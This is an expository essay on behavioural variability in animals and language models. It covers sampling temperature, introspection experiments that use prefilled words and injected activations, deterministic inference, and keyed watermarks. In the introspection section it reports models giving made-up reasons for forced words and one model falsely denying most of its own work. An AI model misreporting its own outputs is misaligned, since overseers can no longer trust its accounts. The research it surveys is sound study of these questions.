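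Variability doesn't respond to training conditions in the usual way. In an experiment by Morris, pigeons had to produce four pecks that differed from the previous two sequences. They succeeded less than 32 percent of the time when they could peck freely, but about 75 percent of the time when the lights went out for two seconds after every peck, even though delays normally make learning harder. Pigeons also do better when the required sequence is longer, and alcohol disrupts repetitive sequences much more than variable ones.

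Neuringer's side can explain several of these results. A bird that pecks at random doesn't need to remember its last peck, so it does no worse when a pause or alcohol makes it forget. Longer sequences also help such a bird, because it is less likely to repeat one of 256 sequences than one of 16. Other findings are harder for him to explain. For example, variability tends to decline just before an expected reward, whereas most rewarded behavior becomes more accurate then. The experiments show that a pigeon's variability depends on its consequences. It remains unclear whether the bird has anything like a temperature setting, which could rise or fall without regard to particular sequences.

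### Rats that face an opponent

Random behavior is especially useful against an opponent who is trying to predict it. In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014) tested rats against such an opponent. On each trial, a rat poked its nose into a central port and then chose the left or right port. A computer used the rat's earlier choices to predict the next one. The rat could earn a reward only if the prediction was wrong, so a rat that chose perfectly at random would succeed half the time.

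The researchers used three computer opponents of increasing strength. The weakest responded only to pronounced habits in a rat's choices. Some rats partly worked out how it behaved and learned to exploit this, succeeding up to 60 percent of the time, which is too often for random choice. The intermediate opponent also responded to slight habits. The strongest used a machine-learning method called boosting to combine many weak patterns in the rat's history into one prediction. Against stronger opponents, the rats' choices contained fewer detectable patterns, and against the strongest they eventually succeeded about 48 percent of the time.

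Such irregular choices could have come from a very complicated strategy, so Tervo and colleagues changed the game, without signaling the change, so that the sequence left, left, right always earned a reward. A rat that kept repeating it would be rewarded on 33 percent of its choices, and one choosing at random on about 16 percent. Rats that had previously faced the intermediate opponent discovered the sequence and reached about 24 percent by the third session. Rats that had faced the strongest opponent stayed at 14.5 percent, even though they had performed the winning sequence about as often as the other rats in the first session and so had the evidence they needed to learn it. The team also simulated a range of learners that tracked the value of many choice patterns. None matched both the rats' success against the strongest opponent and their poor performance in the new game.

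The researchers then found a way to switch this mode on and off. They changed the noradrenaline signal from the locus coeruleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem, to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain that seems to store an animal's understanding of how its situation works. When they increased this signal in rats that had faced the intermediate opponent, the rats failed to learn the winning sequence. When they suppressed it in rats that had faced the strongest opponent, the rats learned normally and reached about 22 percent. Each group contained only five animals, but the two interventions had opposite effects, and suppressing dopamine from a different region did not restore learning.

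Tervo and colleagues summarize the mechanism as a weighted mixture. One simple way to write it is

*p* = *w m* + (1 − *w*) *b*

where *p* is the probability of going left, *m* is the probability recommended by the rat's understanding of the game, *b* is its habitual leaning toward the left, and *w* is the weight on that understanding. Suppose *m* is 1 and *b* is 0.5. With *w* at 0.8 the rat goes left 90 percent of the time, and with *w* at 0.1 only 55 percent. More noradrenaline lowers *w*. Raising the temperature of a language model similarly weakens the influence of the network's scores.

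The rats did not regulate their variability perfectly. When the researchers silenced the anterior cingulate cortex during play against the intermediate opponent, success rose from 44.5 to 47.6 percent, so these rats would have done better if they had become random sooner. The rats that had become random stayed that way after the game changed, and missed many rewards as a result. People seem to have similar difficulties. In *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, players made more random choices after losing, and those who did so most were less successful against both simulated and real opponents. The paper nevertheless describes random choice as a "safe default" against an opponent strong enough to predict the player.

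These findings complicate both sides of the dispute about language models. Those who dismiss sampled variation because it comes from a noise source attached to an otherwise regular process would have to explain why the finch is different. But citing the finch in defense of sampled variation is also difficult, because animals adjust how much their behavior varies. The finch's song grows steadier when it sings to a female, and rats become random when their attempts to outguess an opponent fail, whereas an ordinary sampler uses the same temperature for arithmetic and poetry.

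### What a model already controls

Even at a fixed temperature, a model's variability can change from step to step, because the network sets the gaps between scores each time. Doubling those gaps has the same effect as halving the temperature. A well-trained network leaves the sampler almost no influence after "seven times eight is", but gives many words a reasonable chance after "Once upon a time there was a".

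A language model's variability partly tracks the need for variety. Training on human writing teaches the network where people's words are predictable and where they are not, which is usually a good guide to where variety is appropriate. But the network learned this in advance, whereas a rat's behavior became more random after its own choices had failed in the game it was playing. A model's scores for possible next words can also change during a conversation, because a user's complaint about repetitive answers becomes part of the context. With ordinary decoding, though, the noise setting stays at the value the developer chose.

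Temperature is a poor control for creativity, though developers sometimes treat it as one. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave Llama 2-Chat a single instruction, "Write a story," and generated 100 stories at each of seven temperatures from almost zero to 2. People rated stories for novelty, coherence and other qualities. Higher temperatures went with slightly more novelty and a more noticeable loss of coherence. The team also compared the stories' content numerically and found that it didn't change substantially with temperature. The study covered only one prompt and one model from 2023, but the result makes sense because temperature changes how often less likely words appear without adding to what the network has learned about stories.

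Training a model to be helpful usually reduces its variability. *From Simulation to Enaction* found this when it compared a base model with its assistant version on open topics. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) offers a possible explanation. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. If people even slightly prefer familiar text, the training will magnify that preference.

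The argument is short enough to follow in symbols. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the model gives to answer *y* before this training, and let *r*(*y*) be the score that *y* earns from human raters. A common training method pushes the model toward high scores while penalizing it for moving too far from its starting point. Its ideal result is

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*) / *β*)

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. Now suppose the score consists of the answer's real quality, *q*(*y*), plus a small bonus for familiarity, α ln π₀(*y*). Substituting this into the formula gives

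π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)<sup>1 + α/*β*</sup> exp(*q*(*y*) / *β*)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training has raised their original probabilities to a power greater than one, as lowering the temperature does. When α equals β, the power is 2, which corresponds to halving the temperature over whole answers. If the model originally chose "Ash" three times for every two choices of "Pewter", the ratio becomes nine to four. The raters didn't intend this, because each of them saw individual answers and could not judge whether a thousand users would all receive the same one.

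### Coin tosses and random numbers on request

For some requests, the right amount of variation is easy to define. A fair coin should land heads half the time, and a random whole number from 1 to 20 should take each value 5 percent of the time. A network could meet such a request by giving equal scores to all the valid answers, and the sampler would then pick one at random.

Models have generally been bad at producing random sequences on request. In *How Random Is Random?* (2024), Van Koevering and Kleinberg compared coin-flip sequences generated by models with ones made up by people. People do this poorly, for example by switching between heads and tails too often. GPT-4 and Llama 3 exaggerated nearly all the human biases tested, while the older GPT-3.5 behaved more randomly. Those models are now out of date, but greater general ability evidently did not make them better at randomness.

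In *Getting an LLM to Set Its Own Temperature*, Parhar (2025) asked Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, for a random whole number from 1 to 20. Each number was a single token, so he could read every number's probability from one calculation instead of sampling thousands of answers. Some numbers were several times as likely as others, even though the temperature was 1. Similarly, GPT-4o strongly favored 7 when Huang and colleagues asked it to think of a number from 1 to 10.

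These failures come from the network's probabilities, since the sampler draws correctly from the probabilities it receives. The network learned from text in which people favor certain numbers. Its later training doesn't necessarily correct this, because "7" is an acceptable reply to any single request for a number, and the fault appears only across many replies.

Raising the temperature would eventually even out the numbers' probabilities, as Parhar notes, because at an infinite temperature every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. But with 50,000 tokens, the chance of getting one of the 20 valid numbers would be 1 in 2,500, and the usual reply would be an unrelated fragment of a word. The method works only if the software first removes every token except the valid answers, as Parhar did for his chart. It is simpler to let the model write and run a line of code that calls an ordinary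 random number generator. The numbers then vary as much as they should, but the variation comes from another source outside the network.

### Letting the model adjust its randomness

Several methods from 2025 give a model more influence over its own variability. In the most direct one, a small program built by Parhar, the model can call a tool to change its temperature partway through an answer. When asked to solve a sum and then write an abstract poem containing the result, the model could lower the temperature for the arithmetic and raise it for the poem. Parhar demonstrated this with Qwen2.5-7B but took no measurements, so it is unclear how often the model chooses sensible values or whether the answers improve.

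*The End of Manual Decoding* (2025) makes the adjustment at every token. The method adds small networks that read *h*, the list of numbers from which the model scores the vocabulary, and predict a temperature and a top-*p* threshold for the next draw:

*T* = *f*(*h*)

The sampler then uses that temperature in place of a fixed one. A threshold is normally a sharp cut-off, which makes training difficult because a tiny change in the threshold may have no effect. The researchers used a gradual cut-off during training so the small networks could learn which settings made the correct next token more probable.

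The reported results are better than those with standard fixed settings, and close to those of the best fixed settings that someone could find by consulting the test answers. The method also predicted lower temperatures when a user asked for less random output. It is the nearest equivalent to LMAN among these methods, because a signal computed from the present situation raises or lowers the amount of noise. But the method learns the right amount of noise from training data, largely from tasks with correct answers. A finch's behavior varies more when exploring will help it later, a purpose that a setting trained to predict the next token lacks.

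*String Seed of Thought* (2025) changes the prompt rather than the sampler. The model writes a string of random-looking characters, then calculates its choice from them. For a coin toss, it might assign a number to each character, add up the numbers, and answer "heads" if the total is even or "tails" if it is odd. For a choice among five options, it could use the remainder after dividing the total by five.

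This can work even though the model is bad at producing random characters, because the calculation combines many small sources of uncertainty. Suppose each character independently has probability *p* of standing for an odd number. The probability that the total of *n* characters is odd is

½ − ½(1 − 2*p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 0.7, a single character would give a very unfair coin, but with eight characters the probability of an odd total is 49.97 percent. The characters a model writes are not independent, so the result will be less even than the formula predicts. The model must also do the arithmetic correctly. Even so, the paper reports that the method brings models much closer to the requested probabilities, with the best results approaching those of a pseudorandom generator. It also reports more varied answers to open-ended requests.

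The unpredictability in this method still comes from the sampler. With greedy decoding and identical arithmetic, the model would write the same string every time and reach the same answer. The model adds a procedure for turning badly distributed noise into well-distributed choices. Because the context contains the request, the model can fit the procedure to it, giving each side of a coin an even chance or each face of a die a one in six chance. In the experiments, however, the person who wrote the prompt told the model to use this procedure, whereas the pigeons started to vary without anyone telling them how.

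*Verbalized Sampling*, the source of the familiarity bias account, proposes a simpler change. The user asks for five jokes about coffee instead of one, and asks the model to state a probability for each. A program or the user can then pick one at random. The reasoning is that a model that favors typical replies will answer a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but will answer a request for several with a list of different ones. The researchers found that this method increased variety in stories, poems and jokes without an evident loss of quality, and that more capable models benefited more.

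The model generates the stated probabilities as text, so they need not match the sampler's behavior. It may write "0.15" beside a joke that it would almost never produce on direct request. But the result shows that training for helpfulness had not erased the less familiar jokes, since the model could still produce them when the request made variety part of a good answer. This suggests that at least some of the narrowness comes from how the model interprets an ordinary request.

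### Whether a model can tell its own temperature

Being able to detect how random its output is would help a model regulate its own randomness. Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan considered this in a 2025 paper on introspection, the ability to know one's own internal states. They asked a Gemini model to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. In their example, the model judged correctly. They counted this as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, because the temperature had affected the sentence and the sentence had led to an accurate report.

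Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report that they have a fever, and the fever caused the report, but they learned of it by reading the thermometer, as anyone else in the room could. Song and colleagues propose that a system introspects only if it can find out about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation.

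They also tested whether the reports were accurate. They asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from *World of Warcraft*), at temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with three attempts at each. Whatever the real setting was, the models almost always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence. Three of the four were also more likely to report a high temperature after writing about an imaginary creature than about an elephant. The models were apparently judging how odd the sentence seemed, which depended much more on the prompt than on the sampler.

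In a second experiment, each model judged sentences that it and the other models had written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. A model with special access to its own state should have done better on its own sentences. No comparison showed this advantage, and accuracy was no better than guessing.

The poor accuracy matters more for regulating variability than the lack of special access. A heating system works with a thermometer anyone can read, as long as the reading is right. If a model misclassified a request for a crazy sentence as a high temperature, it would reduce its randomness just when the user had asked for something unusual.

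This failure is unsurprising given how a model produces text. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, and does not normally include the setting in the context, so the network can infer the temperature only from the tokens already sampled. With the scores of 2, 1 and 0 used earlier, the sampler picks the least likely token, C, about 9 percent of the time at temperature 1 and about 19 percent at temperature 2. Many such unlikely tokens in a row would therefore be strong evidence of the higher temperature.

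In principle, the network could detect them more easily than a reader could, because it computed the probabilities from which each token was drawn, while a reader would have to estimate those probabilities. A model that compared its earlier probabilities with the tokens actually chosen could satisfy even the stricter definition of introspection. Song and colleagues found no sign that their four models did this, though they leave open whether larger or better models might. A developer could also write the temperature into the prompt, and the model could then report it correctly every time, but it would be getting the temperature from the prompt rather than through introspection.

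## Whether it matters that the noise is added from outside

Turing described the arrangement behind a modern sampler in 1950. A digital computer with a random element, he wrote, might have an instruction such as "Throw the die and put the resulting number into store 1000." The rest of the program then reads that number from storage as it would read any other. This arrangement suggests a simple argument against calling sampled output spontaneous:

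1. Behavior is spontaneous only if its variation originates in the system that behaves.
2. A language model's random numbers come from outside the network.
3. The variation they cause is therefore not spontaneous.

The conclusion follows only if the system in the first premise is the same thing as the network in the second, and there are reasons to doubt that. The first premise also needs a clearer account of what it means for variation to originate somewhere.

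### Where the system ends

If the system is the network alone, the second premise is true. But the network computes the same scores every time it receives the same context, apart from rounding differences, so it has no variability to call spontaneous. It also outputs only scores, not text, so someone who says that a model wrote "Pewter" is talking about the network together with a routine that selects tokens.

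If the system includes both the network and its sampler, the noise comes from inside the system. The sampler's random number generator still needs a seed, which may come from the user or the computer's clock, but after that it runs without further input.

The widest boundary covers the whole deployed agent, including the program that runs the agent loop, its stored memories and its tools. This system may contain several random number generators, since the model can write and run code that calls one besides the one used for sampling.

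| Boundary | Where the random draw happens | What can still cause variation from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Outside | The drawn tokens and the batch size |
| Network and sampler | Inside | The seed and the batch size |
| Deployed agent | Inside | The seed, the batch size, web pages and people's replies |

The middle boundary fits the dispute best, because people apply the word "spontaneous" to answers, and a model can't answer without some way of selecting tokens. The argument as stated therefore fails. But redrawing the boundary doesn't change how the parts work together. If a man picks a restaurant by rolling a die, the choice would be no more his own if the die were inside his body. The critic can drop the claim about location and argue instead that nothing else in the system influences the random numbers, which is true of an ordinary sampler wherever the boundary lies.

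### How the network receives a drawn token

After the sampler draws "Pewter", the software adds it to the context, and the network processes it as new input. A developer can also write words directly into the model's part of the conversation, which engineers call prefilling. If the context is otherwise the same, the network performs the same calculation whether the sampler drew "Pewter" or a developer typed it, so no network could tell the two cases apart.

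A language model might be able to tell whether it had made a word likely. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Claude models made by Anthropic, where he works. He showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually called it an accident.

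Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but added the internal activity pattern for "bread" while the network processed the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 was now less likely to describe the word as unintended, and its replies sometimes included a made-up reason for it. The effect depended on the pattern matching the forced word, and it did not appear when he added the pattern after the forced answer. The model's replies about the word therefore seem to depend partly on what the network had computed before the word appeared. Lindsey calls such abilities "highly unreliable", and the effect was weaker in most of the other Claude models he tested.

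*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test with longer insertions. The researchers generated 1,527 questions about simple preferences, such as independent or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text favoring the opposite choice and asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier words. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 percent of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never raised a false alarm. With the most effective prompting they tried, it detected 95 percent of the insertions in its reasoning.

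But some of this success came from recognizing writing style, and some models used even more superficial clues. In one set of transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left behind. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing almost everything in a set of programming transcripts, including most of its own successful work.

*From Simulation to Enaction*, which Lindsey co-wrote, looked for the comparison inside an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers asked the model to think of a food, began its answer with "Haggis is", and told it to report whether someone had supplied the opening. In the five subject areas where short openings reliably triggered detection, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 56 to 99 percent. The researchers then replaced the network's stored values for the user's request with those from a request that asked about haggis directly.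 The probability fell below 1 percent in four areas and to 16 percent in the fifth, although the answer had not changed.

The same paper found that the network keeps track of how surprising each new token is. The surprise of a token with probability *p* is

*S* = −ln *p*

and the entropy *H*, measured here with natural logarithms, is the average surprise to expect from a draw. The researchers added tokens of varying likelihood to a fixed context and measured how much the entropy changed at the next step. The change was roughly

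Δ*H* / *H* ≈ *a* (*S* − *H*) / *H* + *β*

where *a* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. In the three-token example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the entropy at temperature 1 is about 0.83. Drawing the likely token A gives a surprise of 0.41, and drawing the unlikely token C gives 2.41. After C, then, the network would tend to spread its next probabilities more evenly than after A. When the researchers artificially strengthened the internal signal for surprise, the entropy rose, so the signal does influence the output.

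This kind of comparison would help a model estimate its own temperature. Song and colleagues found no sign of such a comparison in their four models' reports, but a network can carry information that doesn't appear in its reports.

Other groups have mostly repeated a different experiment of Lindsey's, in which a model has to detect when someone has added a pattern to its internal activity. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of this ability in three open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also found some evidence for it, but the results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarizes this research and reports that models detect a change much more reliably than they identify it. Adding a pattern also makes them more likely to answer yes, and they cannot reliably distinguish a change to their internal activity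 from a change to the text they read.

These replications support Lindsey's general method more than his result about inserted words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another concern called causal bypassing, in which an intervention causes an accurate report without going through the internal state that the report describes. In the "bread" experiment, for example, the added pattern might just make the model more willing to defend the word. The pattern did not work when Lindsey added it later, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation.

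If a model recognizes its own words by checking how likely they were, it will sometimes misclassify a word the sampler draws. At a high temperature, the sampler may pick a word the network gave very little probability, and the model would have the same grounds for disowning it as it had for "bread". The noise then resembles interference from outside. At ordinary temperatures, most draws are words the network had made fairly likely, so the model has no such grounds for disowning them.

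### Whether brains are any different

People treat a fly's turns as its own behavior even though its neurons are noisy too. If a chance event in a neuron's membrane counts as the fly's own, it seems arbitrary not to count a random number generator in the computer that runs the model as the model's own.

Some of the noise in an animal's neurons also comes partly from outside the animal. Heat keeps the molecules in a neuron in random motion, and a small insect's temperature largely follows that of the surrounding air. If spontaneous behavior required variation that nothing outside the animal helped supply, the standard example, a fly in a white drum, might not qualify. A definition that excludes this example is too strict, so the first premise needs a weaker sense of "originates".

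Perhaps variation belongs to a system if the system shapes and uses its noise. Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues accept a similar requirement in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, writing that "indeterminism alone is insufficient" and that a meaningful process should benefit from its randomness. The zebra finch meets this standard well, since LMAN supplies more variation when the bird practices than when he sings to a female.

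A language model partly meets this condition, because the network sets the gaps between token scores. The network doesn't affect the random numbers, but a finch presumably doesn't select each irregular burst of firing in LMAN either, since activity it selected would no longer be noise.

The clearer difference is that the Bengalese finches learned from the chance variations in pitch that spared them the burst of noise, whereas a model's weights don't change when a sampler happens to produce an unusually good answer. That answer has no effect on the next user's conversation unless somebody saves it.

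During training, however, models do learn from random samples that happen to score well. In reinforcement learning, developers have the model sample many answers, then adjust its weights to make the high-scoring ones more likely. This is close to the finch's trial and error, with a scoring program in place of the bird's own hearing.

Turing recommended giving a learning machine a random element to help it search for solutions. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only answer is 81, which takes 31 attempts to reach by counting up from 51 and an average of 149 by drawing numbers at random. Counting is faster here, but Turing was thinking of problems with many solutions, where a systematic search may have to cross a long stretch that contains none. He expected learning to be this kind of problem, because many different ways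 of behaving would satisfy a teacher.

If "originates" is used in the weaker sense, the argument from injected noise has some force against a deployed model with fixed weights, because nothing in the model retains the results of its chance variations. The argument has much less force against the same model during training. In both cases, it doesn't matter that the random number generator is physically separate from the model.

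### Replacing the noise

The kind of generator matters little. Suppose an engineer records every random number that a sampler uses in a conversation, disconnects the generator, and reruns the conversation with the recorded list. If the arithmetic is also the same, the model writes the same text, token for token.

Next, she replaces the list with the decimal digits of π, taken in pairs. The first eight pairs give 0.14, 0.15, 0.92, 0.65, 0.35, 0.89, 0.79 and 0.32. In the three-token example at temperature 1, these would select A, A, C, A, A, B, B and A. Token A appears five times, B twice and C once, fairly close to their probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. The text would differ from the first version, but a reader could not tell which one came from π. Nor could a reader tell ordinary sampled text from text made with the keyed watermarks that some developers use, which replace ordinary random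 numbers with ones computed from a secret key.

Finally, she connects the sampler to a resistor, in which heat produces tiny voltage fluctuations, and converts those fluctuations into numbers between 0 and 1. Now nobody can repeat a run unless they recorded the fluctuations. The text still reads the same way, and "Ash" still appears about 30 percent of the time.

If the engineer gave a thousand copies of the model the same list and started each at the beginning, all of them would suggest the same name for the grey cat. With separate resistors, the names would vary. Users could notice this difference by comparing conversations, but they could not identify the source from any single conversation.

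Turing took a similar view in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk from 1951. He said that a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have free will, and that one way to do this is to make its behavior depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He added that this was not really necessary, because it is easy to design a machine that looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. The random element also would not solve what he considered the main problem, how to program a machine to think.

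The philosopher Diane Proudfoot interprets Turing's concept of intelligence as "response-dependent", meaning that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how people respond to it. She extends this approach to his remarks on free will. If spontaneity were also response-dependent, the thought experiment would almost settle the matter. A person who could not tell the digits of π from a resistor's noise would respond to both in the same way, so both outputs would be equally spontaneous.

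But spontaneity in the strong sense depends on causes, and identical behavior can have different causes. The saliva of Pavlov's dogs would look the same whether it was spontaneous or a response to footsteps that nobody had noticed. So whether a stimulus or an internal process produced a behavior can decide whether it is spontaneous, even if the behavior is the same either way.

The three replacements don't change a fact of that kind. The list, the digits of π and the resistor all supply numbers unrelated to the text, and the sampler uses them in the same way. Someone who accepts thermal noise as a source of spontaneity but rejects pseudorandom numbers as fake is relying on a difference in how predictable the numbers are, which is a separate property.

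How directly the noise produces the behavior matters more than whether it is added from outside. Suppose a biologist used light to switch on a fly's descending neurons at times from a stored list, with the intervals matched to those of natural turns. The fly would seem to turn spontaneously, but she would have triggered every turn. Now suppose she could replace only the small chance fluctuations inside its neurons with recorded ones. The fly's own circuits would still determine which fluctuations grew into a turn, so it would be odd to say she had made the fly turn.

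A sampler falls between these two cases. The random number directly selects a token, much as the light triggers a turn, but the network sets each token's probability. The more one token's probability exceeds the others', the more the network determines the result.

### Noise from inside the calculation

Karelin and colleagues avoid the problem of the separate generator by starting from the variation that remains at temperature zero. They attribute this variation to rounding on parallel hardware, which adds numbers in an arbitrary order, and to deep networks chaotic enough to magnify a tiny difference into a different text. They therefore call each run "irrepeatable". They compare this with mortality, because a living thing follows a path it can never repeat, while an ordinary program can be stopped and restored without loss. They suggest that this unpredictability may help to explain what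 large models can do.

This account places the variation inside the network's calculation, but its claim that runs are unrepeatable is too strong. Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation mainly to batch size instead, and removed it by fixing the order of addition. Karelin and colleagues acknowledge that deterministic methods exist but are slower, and suspect that complete determinism may be impractical for the most advanced models. It may well be too expensive for a busy service, but the comparison with mortality requires runs that are impossible to repeat even in principle.

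Turing's paper helps to explain why such repetition is possible. He observed that moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimeter might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He wrote that computers are different because they move between clearly separated states, so very small errors do not grow this way. This is compatible with the claim that networks magnify tiny differences, because the two claims concern different kinds of error. A computer ignores a slight disturbance in a voltage, since it reads every switch as either on or off, but a rounding difference changes a stored number, and a program may magnify that change. If the additions happen in the same order, the stored numbers will be the same.

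Being unrepeatable would not make a system lifelike, since an avalanche is unrepeatable too. Karelin and colleagues agree, and their proposed test also requires output that stays meaningful and adapts to its context. A system fails their test if removing the randomness would not affect its behavior, because the randomness then plays no constructive role.

The condition is best read as requiring the randomness to contribute to the meaningful and adaptive part of the behavior. Read literally, it requires only that removing the randomness changes the behavior, which is true of any source of variation. For example, removing the rounding differences reduced the 80 answers about Richard Feynman to one.

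On that reading, rounding noise appears to fail. With a fixed order of addition, a model can still answer questions and adjust to its context, and nobody has shown that it does so any worse. Thinking Machines Lab also reports an experiment in which numerical differences harmed training. The company used reinforcement learning to train a model to solve mathematics problems, with one program generating answers and another updating the weights. Because the programs' arithmetic differed slightly, the probabilities used in training did not quite match those that had produced the answers. Without a statistical correction, the model's performance collapsed partway through training. When the company made the two programs agree exactly, training ran smoothly without the correction.

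This was a single experiment, and it concerned a mismatch between two programs more than variation between runs. Still, Karelin and colleagues offer less evidence for the opposing view. They point out that the variation became noticeable as models improved, but larger models also need more parallel hardware and often use shorter number formats, so model size could explain both trends. They also cite 1990s work in which researchers added noise to simulations while evolving robot controllers, so that the controllers would cope better with the real world. That is good evidence for adding noise during training, but it doesn't show that a finished system benefits from rounding differences.

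The sampler's noise meets the same condition much better. Without it, some models fall into loops, and users who make the same request get much the same answer. But the engineer in the thought experiment could swap one source of random numbers for another with no loss, so the model needs noise but not from any particular source. Karelin and colleagues want the randomness to be intrinsic as well as useful. In current models, the noise that arises inside the calculation seems to be useless, and the sampler's noise comes from a part that anyone can replace.

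### What the variety is good for

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) defends variability more strongly. Responding to Thinking Machines Lab, it claims that "deterministic inference kills" several important abilities of language models. It treats a model as a distribution over possible answers, so a single fixed answer gives a misleading picture of the model.

Their evidence is four comparisons between single deterministic runs and repeated sampling. They report that single runs hide how often a model fails when someone rewords its instructions, and that some abilities that seem to emerge suddenly in larger models don't show up under greedy decoding. They also report that methods that combine several lines of reasoning are less accurate without sampling, and that tests based on single runs underestimate the risk of harmful answers.

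The last two claims are easy to check with simple arithmetic. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 60 percent of the time and a program takes the majority answer from five attempts. If each attempt is simply right or wrong and the attempts are independent, the majority is right with probability

10(0.6)<sup>3</sup>(0.4)<sup>2</sup> + 5(0.6)<sup>4</sup>(0.4) + (0.6)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.68

Five identical answers would be no better than one. Similarly, if a model gives a dangerous reply to 1 percent of requests of some kind, a single greedy answer probably won't reveal this, while 300 independent samples have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one dangerous reply.

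These are good reasons to sample, but not to keep the arithmetic irregular. A server that always adds numbers in the same order can still run at a temperature of 0.8 with 300 different seeds and produce 300 varied answers, any of which a safety tester can reproduce later. Thinking Machines Lab's training experiment itself relied on sampling. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical variation at the start of their paper and grant that exact repeatability is valuable for finding faults. The slogan about deterministic inference blurs that distinction, because the comparisons they describe show what is lost by generating only one answer, not by making that answer repeatable.

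Joshi and colleagues also call variability the heart of "artificial cognition", a claim that evidence of its usefulness doesn't establish. A polling company gets better results by choosing which households to call at random, but nobody would describe its calls as spontaneous for that reason. In the majority vote, a program outside the network requests the five attempts and counts the answers. If the system includes that program and the rest of the deployed agent, it does use its noise, as the finch does. The network and its sampler alone only produce five separate answers, none of which affects the others.

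## Unpredictability and its dependence on the observer

A household that a polling company picks at random cannot know that its phone will ring, but the employee who holds the list of numbers can. The same event may be unpredictable to one person and certain to another, depending on what they know and how much they can calculate. A simple measure is the chance that an observer's best guess is right. If *I* is the observer's information and *Y* is the system's output, that chance is

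*G* = max<sub>*y*</sub> *P*(*Y* = *y* | *I*)

A user who has asked many times for the grey cat's name can guess "Ash" and be right about 30 percent of the time. An engineer with the weights, the context and the decoding settings can calculate that 30 percent from one run of the network, even for a prompt nobody has tried. But she can't guess the next answer any better than the user can unless she also knows the seed. With the seed and identical arithmetic, *G* rises to 1, although the model and its answer haven't changed.

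*DiFR* (2025) describes a practical use of this: checking whether a company that runs a model for others has configured it correctly. If the checker has the model and shares a random seed with the company, the checker can work out which tokens the company should have produced. One version of the test reliably detects a wrong configuration using 5,000 to 10,000 tokens of output. The same text looks like ordinary random sampling to anyone who lacks the model or the seed.

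### Watermarks that only a key holder can detect

Text watermarks rely on this difference between observers. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, described the idea in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022). Instead of drawing fresh random numbers for each token, the software calculates them from a secret key and the last few tokens of the text. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, sets out the rule. The calculation gives each candidate token *i* a number *u<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the highest value of

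*p<sub>i</sub>* / (−ln *u<sub>i</sub>*)

This is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to the scores, so across many keys each token is still chosen in proportion to its probability.

In Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the example is a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" and could continue with "overcast" or "grey". The table uses made-up probabilities and numbers to show how the rule chooses:

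| Probability of "grey" | Probability of "overcast" | Number for "grey" | Number for "overcast" | Word selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.60 | overcast |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.60 | grey |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.81 | overcast |

When two words are equally likely, the one with the higher number is chosen. A less likely word needs a much higher number to be chosen over a more likely one.

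Someone with the key can recalculate the number behind each word from the text, without the prompt or the model. In text from any other source, these numbers average about 0.5, because whoever wrote it chose the words without the key. In watermarked text, the average is higher. For example, when two words are equally likely, the chosen word has the larger of two random numbers, which averages two thirds.

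Suppose one token in five is an even choice of this kind and the context completely determines the rest. The text's average is then about 0.533. Over 100 tokens, the average in unmarked text typically varies by about 0.029 by chance, so a result of 0.533 is weak evidence of a watermark. Over 1,000 tokens it varies by only about 0.009, so the same result is strong evidence. Aaronson's own test gives extra weight to numbers close to 1, and Lattimore proposes another test that should, in theory, need fewer tokens.

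Readers without the key cannot see any of this because the calculation uses a pseudorandom function. Lecture notes from MIT define it as a keyed function that no observer with realistic computing power can distinguish from a truly random one, except with negligible probability. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every key against a long enough text and find the right one. So unpredictability depends on the observer's computing power as well as their information.

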